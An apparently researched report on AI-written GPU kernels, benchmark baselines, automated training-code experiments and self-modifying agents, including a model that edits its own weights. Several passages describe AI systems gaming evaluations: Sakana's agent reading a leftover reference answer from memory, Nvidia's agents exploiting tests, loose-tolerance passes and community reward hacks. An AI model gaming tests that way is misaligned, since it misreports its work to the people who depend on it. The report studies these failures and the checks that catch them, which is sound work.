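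The last step is to score the model. *KernelBench* (2025), which most later benchmarks build on, uses the share of tasks on which the model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. Suppose a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks, and 25 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch, including 5 that are more than twice as fast. It scores 25% for p = 1 and 5% for p = 2.

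### The choice of baseline

The same kernel can look excellent or useless depending on the baseline. Take an invented kernel that runs in 0.20 milliseconds:

| Compared with | Time | Result for the new kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 2.00 ms | 10x |
| PyTorch with its compiler | 0.40 ms | 2x |
| An expert library | 0.19 ms | 0.95x |
| The hardware limit | 0.15 ms | 75% of the limit |

Plain PyTorch is slow here because it runs each step of the calculation as a separate kernel, which writes its result to main memory for the next to read. The compiler merges some of these steps, and the experts have also tuned their merged kernel for the chip. A company that already uses the expert library would lose about 5% in speed by switching to the new kernel, even though the new kernel could truthfully be advertised as ten times as fast as plain PyTorch.

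The size of a measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. In *D2K-BENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write kernels for 26 tasks. The paper's scores imply that Astra's kernels were on average about 48 times as fast as PyTorch, 2.7 times as fast as the first correct kernels from another AI model, and 1.15 times as fast as kernels written by experts.

The hardware limit is the minimum running time from the roofline model, which Nvidia calls the speed of light. Unlike the other baselines, it doesn't change when someone improves PyTorch. SOL-ExecBench combines it with a software baseline. If T is the kernel's time, B the baseline's time and L the limit, then:

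score = (B − L) / [(T − L) + (B − L)]

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. With compiled PyTorch as the baseline, the invented kernel scores 0.25 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 0.83.

Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over the PyTorch reference and how far the kernel was from the limit. This is plausible because PyTorch is much further from the limit on some tasks than on others. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes Nvidia's tool for calculating these limits, reports that PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times the minimum time on KernelBench's single operations but 54.6 times on its complete models. A 5x speedup on an average complete model would still leave it taking about 11 times the minimum.

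The limit applies only to the calculation in the reference, though. On one of their tasks, Li and colleagues found that some kernels ran faster than the limit by using an algorithm with fewer operations.

### KernelBench, then and now

KernelBench has 250 main tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models. In the first tests, published in February 2025, the models got one attempt at each task and beat plain PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

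Newer models do much better on the single operations. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested GPT-5.6 on 56 of them. It wrote correct kernels for 51, and 22 of these were faster than the best of three PyTorch baselines, with a median speedup of 1.235x. The best open-weight model they tested, which is much smaller, solved 17 tasks even with three rounds of attempts. The chip and baselines differ from those used in 2025, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't give an exact rate of progress.

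*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) checks correctness more strictly and lets PyTorch use TF32, a shortened number format that Nvidia's matrix units process faster. These changes lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43x to 0.88x. None of the seven models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged more than 1x on any difficulty level. An engineer could still use the kernels that beat PyTorch and keep PyTorch for the rest, but much of the earlier speedup came from a slow baseline and weak checks.

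### CompoundingKernel

A model does much better when it can test and revise its kernels for days. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that wrote a correct kernel for each of the 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark Nvidia made with problems taken from 124 AI models. On 11 November 2026, these kernels ranked first on three of the benchmark's four public leaderboards. On the 209 problems those three cover, they ran on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline.

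That baseline is faster than the plain PyTorch reference. Nvidia produced it by having AI agents optimise the reference using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so it isn't a collection of expert kernels. The AI-written kernels were 11.2 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler on Amazon's own GPUs.

The search resembles AlphaEvolve's, except that a language model also chooses which earlier kernel to build on. For each problem, a controller agent reads an archive of all the correct kernels so far, picks one and suggests a change. Another agent makes the change, compiles the kernel and times it. If the new kernel is correct, it goes into the archive. More than a thousand agent sessions ran at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5.

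The archive keeps slow kernels because some of them lead to better ones. On one problem, an agent replaced the attention code in a kernel that ran at 9.71 times the baseline's speed, and the speed fell to 1.52x. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded the new code. The next agent found that this code was using too many registers, the chip's fastest storage, and raised the speed to 7.10x. A third agent combined the new attention code with the best kernel from elsewhere in the archive and reached 13.97x. Later versions reached 27.36x.

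Early in the run, agents were queuing for GPUs that were only about 13% busy. Each agent reserved a GPU for the whole test, including the time its code spent compiling on a CPU. After the team moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs.

A separate experiment gave a similar result. The team compared the language-model controller with a fixed rule for choosing kernels. In equal time, the controller did better on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. At the same number of attempts, it did better on only 15 problems, so its choices were no better than the rule's.

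Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits the search. They haven't tested this directly by varying the number of agents, and the 3.6x gain came from several changes at once. If they are right, adding agents won't speed up such work much unless the agents can also run more tests or run them faster. The limit would probably be tighter for research on training methods, where one test can take days instead of seconds.

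The gains also shrank quickly, with the first 2% of the kernels evaluated bringing 81% of the total improvement. The system improved the kernels and, with some help from people, the program that ran the agents. The paper calls the system self-improving, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not change during the run, and the search for each problem started without the results of the others.

### AVO against expert attention kernels

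Attention is harder to speed up because experts have tuned it for years. Chen, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia (*AVO*, 2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on an attention kernel for seven days. The agent could read Nvidia's manuals and the code of FlashAttention-4. It explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions of the kernel.

Language models use causal attention, in which each token relates only to itself and earlier tokens. For causal attention, the final kernel was 0.4 to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations, and 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. For attention without this restriction, it was 1.8 to 2.4% faster than cuDNN's kernel on long inputs and not measurably faster or slower on shorter ones.

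The agent's largest single improvement changed how the kernel rescales a running total. An earlier version checked each time whether rescaling was necessary. The agent made the kernel multiply every time, by 1 if nothing had to change, because the extra multiplication took less time than having the threads wait for the check. This made the kernel 8.1% faster on unrestricted attention and 1.6% faster on causal attention.

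Most of the difference between Amazon's 4.40x and a gain of 3.5% probably comes from the baselines. The same Nvidia agent wrote code that ran up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library on GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention that experts have had less time to tune.

Even a small gain on attention is impressive after so much expert work, but attention is only one part of a model's computation. The kernel also covers only the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and training needs a backward pass too. Nvidia ran the tests itself, using the same input sizes as in the search, so the kernel's advantage may be smaller on other sizes.

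### Do the models lack ideas or skill?

A model may write a slow kernel because it fails to produce the right design, or because it can't turn a good design into efficient code. Li and colleagues built *D2K-BENCH* to separate these causes. They chose 26 tasks on which experts had found a clever algorithm or a better way to move data. Each of five models did every task twice, once with only the task description and once with an explanation of the experts' design but none of their code.

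One task comes from Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The obvious program updates a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers five times. The experts first combine several updates in smaller matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, so they update the large one only twice.

A score of 1 is the speed of Claude Fable 5's first correct kernels, and the experts' kernels score 2.33. With the explanations, the models' average score rose from 1.46 to 1.95. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 1.38 to 2.31, almost the experts' level, so it had mostly been missing the ideas. GLM-5.3 improved only from 1.18 to 1.34, which suggests that it also had trouble implementing them.

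GPT-6 Astra scored 2.68 without help and 3.33 with it. It beat the experts unaided, which is strong evidence that AI-written kernels can now compete with good human ones. But the experts' kernels come largely from public libraries that have to serve many users and input sizes, while the models' kernels had to be fast only on the benchmark's 85 combinations of task and size.

### Kernels from a production cluster

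A benchmark that counts every task equally can reward models for operations that hardly matter in practice. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from records of Alibaba's inference clusters, which have more than 10,000 chips. Its benchmark has 30 operations with 440 input sizes and weights each operation by its share of the clusters' computing time. One attention operation accounts for 36% of the score, and the top five together account for 64%.

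For each operation, the researchers divided the minimum time on the hardware by the kernel's time, then took the weighted average. An operation with no correct kernel counted as zero. The last two columns below compare running times on the median operation among those the model solved.

| Agent | Correct | Share of hardware limit | Against compiled PyTorch | Against production kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
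| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 10.7% | 3.06x | 0.85x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 5.9% | 2.29x | 0.99x |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 4.7% | 1.10x | 0.19x |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 4.3% | 0.94x | 0.33x |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 1.5% | 0.97x | 0.33x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 1.2% | 0.63x | 0.12x |

No model beat Alibaba's production kernels on the median operation. Claude Opus 4.7 came very close, but it reached a much smaller share of the hardware limit than GPT-5.5. Claude did well on operations that mainly move data, but on those that mainly do arithmetic, its median kernel ran at less than 1% of the possible speed. Many of the operations that take the most computing time mainly do arithmetic.

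Some correct answers also contained little of the code the researchers had asked for. The models had to write in FlyDSL, a programming language for kernels, but many called existing PyTorch or vendor functions instead. Qwen3.7-Max solved 84.8% of the tasks, but FlyDSL code accounted for only 43.8% of the running time of its code.

These results probably understate what AI can do on more familiar systems. The researchers chose FlyDSL because the models' training data contained almost none of it, and they ran most tests on an unnamed non-Nvidia chip. The models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. When Yang and colleagues gave an agent a large library of example kernels and optimisation advice, its kernels beat the production versions of both attention operations in the test. But Amazon's team got no measurable gain from making its agents read reference documents. Perhaps such documents help most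 with a language that is rare in the model's training data.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations.

Outsiders soon tried the published code. One reported that a kernel with a huge claimed speedup was slower than PyTorch. On 20 February another, miru_why on X, wrote that the agent had got its 100x speedup by "hacking the eval script". Qu and colleagues attribute the false speedup to reused reference memory. The evaluator had computed the correct answer with PyTorch and left it in the GPU's memory, and a new kernel could then receive the same memory for its output. Even if the kernel computed nothing, the evaluator found the correct answer there and recorded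 an extremely short time.

Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the evaluation code. The company tightened the checks and said it would revise its paper. In September 2025, Sakana researchers published a benchmark with stricter tests. The error was discovered quickly because Sakana had released its kernels.

### How a speedup can be false

Nobody has to intend such an error, since a search also keeps kernels that merely benefit from a flaw in the evaluator. When Nvidia ran its own agents on SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the submissions for exploiting the rules or the tests. The causes fall into six groups:

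| Cause | What goes wrong | Checks in later benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | The inputs don't expose a wrong kernel | Several sets of random inputs, extreme values |
| Loose tolerance | The permitted error is larger than the correct numbers | Error limits relative to the size of the output |
| Reduced precision | The kernel calculates with fewer digits than the task requires | Tighter tolerances, rules on number formats |
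| Timing errors | Some work happens outside the timed period, or the chip's clock rate differs | Waiting for all work to finish, fixed clock rates, protected timing code |
| Skipped work | The kernel reuses an old result or leaves out part of the calculation | Fresh inputs and memory for every run, inspection of the code |
| Narrow input sizes | The kernel is correct or fast only for the tested sizes | Additional sizes that the model hasn't seen |

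Agarwal and colleagues found a simple example of loose tolerance in KernelBench. The softmax operation turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. In one task each row has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025. At the 16-bit precision they used, the benchmark allowed an error of 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed.

Two kernels in their results benefited from this. One applied softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 numbers, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a 1.74x speedup, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283x, which made them suspicious because no GPU could move the required data that fast. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would have caught both. A tensor of zeros would have passed 4 of the 60 tasks they examined, so they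 left those tasks out of their results.

Reduced precision is harder to judge, because using shorter numbers is also a legitimate way to make AI faster. The speedup is false when the task requires more accuracy than the kernel delivers. On one 32-bit problem, Amazon's best early kernel did some multiplications in 16 bits and ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline. It passed the official test but failed on other sizes, because the rounding errors grew when it added up more numbers. The corrected version reached only 4.17x, but the search continued from there and eventually reached 15.20x.

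Timing can mislead researchers even when the kernel is correct. Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock rate than the benchmark's official ones, which made the average speedup over all 235 problems look like 5.30x instead of 4.47x. Timing errors can also hide real gains. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew a genuine speedup because their timing program had let the GPU slow down between runs. They counted ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, and two of those errors had hidden real results.

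Passing all of these checks doesn't prove that a kernel is correct. Amazon's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, far too long for people to review as fast as the agents write them. Qu and colleagues found no mathematical proof tool that could handle the new features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so they had to rely on testing.

### From a benchmark score to a training run

Benchmarks are useful for comparing models. In the *D2K-BENCH* tests without expert explanations, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were about twice as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's, with the same tasks, chip and number of turns. Like OpenAI's processor tests, this is good evidence that the newer model is better at the task, but not that AI-written kernels helped to build that model.

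A benchmark score is a poor guide to the time saved in training, because the saving also depends on each operation's share of training time (Amdahl's law). Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a medium-sized language model. Matrix multiplication and attention kernels that they considered already optimal took 64.4% of the time. Operations for which AI might write better kernels took only 16.1%, and most of the rest was spent updating the weights, a step already limited by memory bandwidth.

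Their results table puts the realistic saving at 2.39%. But one gets this figure only by using the success rate and speedup they measured on kernels for recommender systems:

16.1% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552) = 2.39%

With GPT-5.6's results on the general KernelBench tasks, where it beat PyTorch on 39.3% of tasks by a median of 1.235x, the saving is about half as large:

16.1% × 39.3% × (1 − 1/1.235) = 1.2%

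This fits the "roughly 1%" they give for language models in their summary. It's a rough estimate from one model on one type of GPU, but it's close to the 1% Google reported for Gemini.

The estimate leaves out any gain on matrix multiplication and attention. AVO's results suggest that those kernels aren't quite optimal. If AI made everything in the 64.4% 3% faster, the training run would take 1.9% less time, which is more than the total saving from the other operations. Nobody has shown such a gain across all of these kernels, but when training large models, speeding up the best-tuned code by a few percent may save more time than speeding up a rare operation 10x.

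A kernel also has to work inside a larger program. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with high benchmark scores often slow down vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, when used in them. The benchmarks mostly test one kernel on one GPU with artificial inputs, while a real program may need a different data format or may conflict with the kernel's compiler. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) therefore includes a way to insert a new kernel into a running system and remove it if it causes problems.

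Higher memory use can also cancel a speedup. In the *KernelBench-Verified* tests, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did. In training, this can force engineers to process fewer examples at once, which may add more time than the kernel saves.

Qu and colleagues at Amazon have not yet tested their kernels in a serving program. They plan to do so and measure how quickly the program produces text. They expect a gain smaller than 4.40x because such programs already use well-tuned kernels.

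## Experiments in which AI improves training code or its own agent program

Since 2025, several groups have given AI agents a whole training program to improve, and others have let an agent rewrite its own program. These experiments come closer to recursive self-improvement than work on faster kernels, which save time inside a training program that people designed. A better training program could produce a better model, and a better agent may be better at making the next change. The experiments also run for many rounds, so researchers can check whether later rounds go faster than earlier ones.

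### The nanoGPT speedrun

Training a frontier model takes weeks, so researchers test agents on much smaller models. Many use the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model with 124 million weights as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. A run counts when the model's validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls to 3.28.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the competition's history (METR, 2026). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7x speedup, adapted ideas for 3.0x and new ideas for 1.6x, which multiply to about 32x. One of the new ideas was Muon, a method for adjusting weights that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5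 later adopted. Ideas from tiny training runs can therefore be useful at full scale, though METR warns that many won't be.

In the official history, four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. One agent merged several steps into a single kernel, and another changed how kernels access memory. An agent called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, which people had missed for months. METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records look similar and there are only four agent records. Nobody has published how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how much the human partners contributed.

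*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the early speedrun records into 19 tasks. In each, the agent received the previous record's code and had to reproduce the next improvement, either without hints or with hints ranging from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. The agents of the time struggled even with detailed hints, although reproducing a known improvement should be easier than finding a new one.

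### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described an experiment he called autoresearch. He gave an agent the training script of nanochat, his open-source project for training small language models. As Jaber and Jaber describe it, the agent edits the 630-line script, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the result is better. In two days on a single GPU, it made about 700 attempts and kept about 20 of the changes.

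Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Fortune (2026) and others reported this as an 11% gain. It is a 1.12x speedup, or an average of about 0.6% per change.

The result is more informative than most kernel speedups because it covers a whole training run and the changes carried over to a larger model. nanochat requires the changes in every leaderboard entry to work at more than one model size, to keep out tricks that suit only one. But both models, with 12 and 24 layers, are tiny by current standards, and a change that helps both may still do nothing for a model thousands of times larger.

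A second round cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, or about 8%. This was slightly less than the saving in the first round, even though Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of acceleration.

Several dozen other people and hundreds of their agents soon worked on the same five-minute task in a project called autoresearch@home. The company Recursive then tried to beat the community's best script with its own automated research system. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) explains that the company's researchers first had to remove some minor reward hacks (changes that improve the score without improving the model) from the community's script. They also ran the cleaned script with ten random seeds, since one lucky run can look like progress. The community's script needed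 about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match the model from Karpathy's original overnight run.

On the nanoGPT speedrun, the same system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a speedup of only 1.03x. People had been working on that record for two years, so most of the easy improvements had already been made. Recursive also had its system start from a plain, unoptimised training script on the five-minute task, and it slightly beat the community's best result. The company points out that this may not be independent discovery, because the public techniques may have been in the training data of the language models behind the system.

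### Eight days on one problem

The best public data on whether such a search speeds up or slows down come from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026). The company tested 18 models in 153 runs on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. A faster kernel doesn't help, so the agent has to make the model it trains learn more from each step. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needs 3,290 steps. The best human entry needs 2,600.

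The table shows how many steps five of the models needed after one day and at the end. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | After one day | At the end | Length of run | Steps saved on day one | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 165 | 75 |
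| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 130 | 23 |

All five agents slowed down after the first day, even though they could build on their own notes and earlier experiments. Fable 5 slowed to about an eighth of its initial pace but still closed 82% of the gap to the human record, a strong result for an agent working alone. A slowdown is expected when a fixed model works on a fixed problem, because it finds the easy improvements first. For the search to accelerate, the model would probably have to get better during the run.

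Newer models do better at the task. After one day, GPT-5.5 had saved 56 steps and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol had saved 130. Opus 4.8 had saved 110, and Opus 5 had saved 245. The exact differences are uncertain because two runs of the same model ended the first day about 54 steps apart, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model.

Much of the work is telling real gains from luck. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with seeds it couldn't change, and the average loss had to be below 3.28 by a small margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. The better models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran all eight only when the results looked good. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run, or because their own code had crashed.

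None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found similar ideas, all of them similar to published work. The best models did better mainly because they ran their experiments more carefully. Prime Intellect isn't sure whether the lack of new ideas comes from the models or from the speedrun, which rewards small refinements.

### From 3x to 52x in Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a much larger speedup. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

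The test stayed the same, so its results are good evidence that newer models are better at this kind of work. Mythos Preview's code ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. The results do not show that Claude can make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times as fast.

The main reason is the starting code. If one person can make a program four times as fast in an afternoon, nobody had tuned it much before. Production training code has had years of expert attention, so the gains there are far smaller, such as the 1% for Gemini. The hardware limit applies here too. If a production run already uses 40% of its chips' arithmetic capacity (an invented but plausible figure), even perfect code for the same calculation could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

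The hardware probably differs too. Prime Intellect describes Anthropic's internal research test as optimising a model on CPUs, which is probably the same task. A frontier training run uses thousands of accelerators that spend part of their time exchanging data with each other, which a program on one machine doesn't have to do.

The human figure of 4x is what a researcher achieves in less than a working day, not the best a person could do. Given a month, the same researcher might reach 20x or 50x. Claude's speed is still valuable, but 52x against 4x doesn't mean that Claude is 13 times as good as a person.

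In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly when Anthropic tried it on production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

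### Agents that rewrite their own program

In all these experiments, the agent improved some other program. An agent can also work on its own agent program, the ordinary code that contains the instructions, tools and memory surrounding the language model. Changing this code is much quicker and cheaper than training a new model.

The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which a group including the researcher Jeff Clune presented in May 2025. The name refers to an older theoretical idea, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests:

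1. An archive holds the working versions of the agent. At the start it contains one simple coding agent.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It prefers versions with high scores, but also ones with few descendants, so weaker versions sometimes get a turn.
3. The parent looks at tasks it failed, proposes a change to its own code and makes the change.
4. The system tests the new version on coding tasks. If the new version works and can still edit code, it goes into the archive.

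After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, but the agent changed its own program, for example by giving itself better tools for viewing and editing files.

Its developers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. This control isolates the effect of recursion, because the agents still changed from round to round but improved agents never did the editing. A second control dropped the archive and always built on the latest version. The full system ended with better agents than either control, so on this task, agents that had become better at programming were apparently also better at improving agents.

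That is some of the most direct evidence for a recursive step, but the task makes such a step easier because editing an agent program and doing well on the benchmarks both take programming skill. An agent that gets better at fixing bugs won't necessarily get better at inventing training methods.

Another system from 2025, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always has the best version so far make the next edit to the agent's code. Its score on a selection of SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%. Its language model also stayed fixed. An agent with a fixed model can improve only by using that model better, and at some point there will be little left to gain.

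*HarnessOpt-Bench* illustrates how much depends on the model that makes the edits. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, had five models improve deliberately simple agent programs, while the model inside each of those programs stayed fixed. They then tested the result on tasks the editing model hadn't seen, and measured how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

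gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If an agent goes from 40% to 70%, for example, the gain is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. When all the models worked with the same tools, Claude Opus 5 achieved the largest gain on each of the four benchmarks, from 0.29 on command-line tasks to 0.63 on questions about office documents. GPT-5.6 Terra gained only 0.04 and 0.14 on the same two. A stronger model is therefore better at improving agent programs, but improving the program doesn't retrain the model.

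### Successors in 2026

More recent systems are designed to make the improvements more general or the process cheaper. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, summarises several of them.

In AIDE², an agent that does machine learning research edits its own program. Results on a hidden test determine whether each change is kept, and the new version runs the next round. Over eight days without human help, the agent found seven successive improvements to its search, memory and handling of long texts. On four benchmarks not used in the process, including one on physical weather forecasting, it matched or beat a production research agent that engineers had tuned by hand. Its rate of reward hacking on a further set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%.

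The transfer to other tasks is encouraging, since a self-editing agent can easily improve only on its own test. But seven improvements in eight days don't show whether the pace was rising. Determining that would require the size and date of each improvement, and a control like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

ELITE is designed to avoid most of the testing. Several copies of an agent each try a different change, and the system then reads their code and merges the compatible changes without comparing them on any tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, ELITE raised its agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the same comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3%. These scores aren't comparable with the 50% from 2025 because the test is different.

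The three methods' final scores were within three points of each other, but the Darwin Gödel Machine took 8.8 times as long as ELITE. If skipping the tests were the only difference, the tests would have taken up about 89% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's time (1 − 1/8.8). The systems also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough indication of how much time testing takes.

### The cost of checking

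Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this directly by counting every token the agents used. They gave the agents 105 tasks from seven software projects and 89 command-line tasks, one after another. The researchers recorded whether an agent had solved each task before letting it learn from that task, so practice on a task couldn't inflate the score for it.

The paper compares several ways to improve an agent while it works through a series of tasks. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the agent program, and EvoSkill writes reusable instructions, called skills. All three test their candidates by running the agent again on recent tasks. The simplest method keeps a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the language model revises the note based on any failures, without a test of whether the new version is better.

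These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 89 command-line tasks, with tokens in millions:

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for the tasks | Tokens for improving the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 69.7% | 186 | 0 |
| Note | 78.7% | 214 | 0.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 | 578 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 | 418 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 | 716 |

Meta-Harness solved seven more tasks than the unimproved agent and used 577 million more tokens, about 82 million per extra task. With the note, the agent solved eight more tasks and used 29 million more tokens, under 4 million per extra task. On average over both models and both sets of tasks, the agent with the note used 66 to 71% fewer tokens than the three elaborate methods, and was never less accurate than any of them.

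Most of the extra tokens went on checking, which accounted for 75% of the tokens Meta-Harness used for improvement, 78% of EvoSkill's and 94% of RRSI's across all the tests. In the table's tests, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest older sets of skills, more than twice as many as it needed to do the tasks. More than half of Meta-Harness's improvement tokens also went into versions that the agent never used afterwards.

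The gains weren't reliable either. With GPT-6 Luna on the same command-line tasks, RRSI solved 61.8%, while the unimproved agent solved 66.3%. The RRSI paper reported gains of up to 4.3 points on benchmarks outside its training tasks, according to Huxiu. But RRSI's developers tuned the agent on a fixed set of tasks before using it, so the two tests measure somewhat different things.

This is a good reason to start with the method that uses fewer tokens, but it doesn't prove that using more tokens on self-improvement is a waste. The one-task difference between the note and Meta-Harness could easily be luck, since Zhang and colleagues used only one order of tasks and didn't repeat the runs. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because about 98% of the improvement tokens for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input, which usually costs less than output, especially when the provider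 has already stored it. A company could also spread the cost of one good agent program over millions of tasks, whereas this experiment spread it over only 89.

Checking whether a change helped may get harder as agents improve, which is a concern for recursive self-improvement. A few tests are enough to show the effect of a small change to a weak agent, but when an agent already solves most tasks, researchers need many more runs to tell a gain of one percentage point from noise. Tests that use less compute would help, as would models that can evaluate a change without running it. Otherwise, each round could take more compute than the last and improve the agent less.

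### A model that edits its own weights

The fixed language model limits all these agents, so an obvious next step is to let the model change itself. Fan, He and colleagues tried this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November 2026. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, its own weights as data and its marked answers to practice math problems. The model could write code to change the weights and test each change on practice problems, but it couldn't use ordinary training. In the main experiment, the researchers' software checked each edit on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

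In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each linear-attention layer and raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The original model often repeated the same sentence until it ran out of tokens. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, so part of the gain comes from finishing more answers rather than from reasoning better.

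Fan and colleagues write that the model in use only gets better from session to session. But The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that every session began with the original weights, so the gains don't build on each other. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. Three different numbers in random order would rise one time in six, so the pattern is weak evidence of progress. Testing for recursion would require having the edited model do the next round of editing and comparing its edits with the original model's.

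Smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew edits that had ruined its answers, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These models mostly added random noise to their weights, while the largest model measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers before editing. Even larger models may do better, but nobody has reported a test.

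In another experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model until it solved nothing. The original model found the faulty part and restored the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% without damage. The repair also worked on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text. The result shows that the model can diagnose a fault in its own kind of network, but repairing damage is a different problem from making an undamaged model smarter.

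In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the company doubleAI reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a small program to its own network as an extra layer, and that its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. Here too, the model made a single improvement and then stopped.

By late November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the weight-editing paper. The newspaper also describes an earlier experiment at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. That model, too, had been repeating itself endlessly. Astra failed to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

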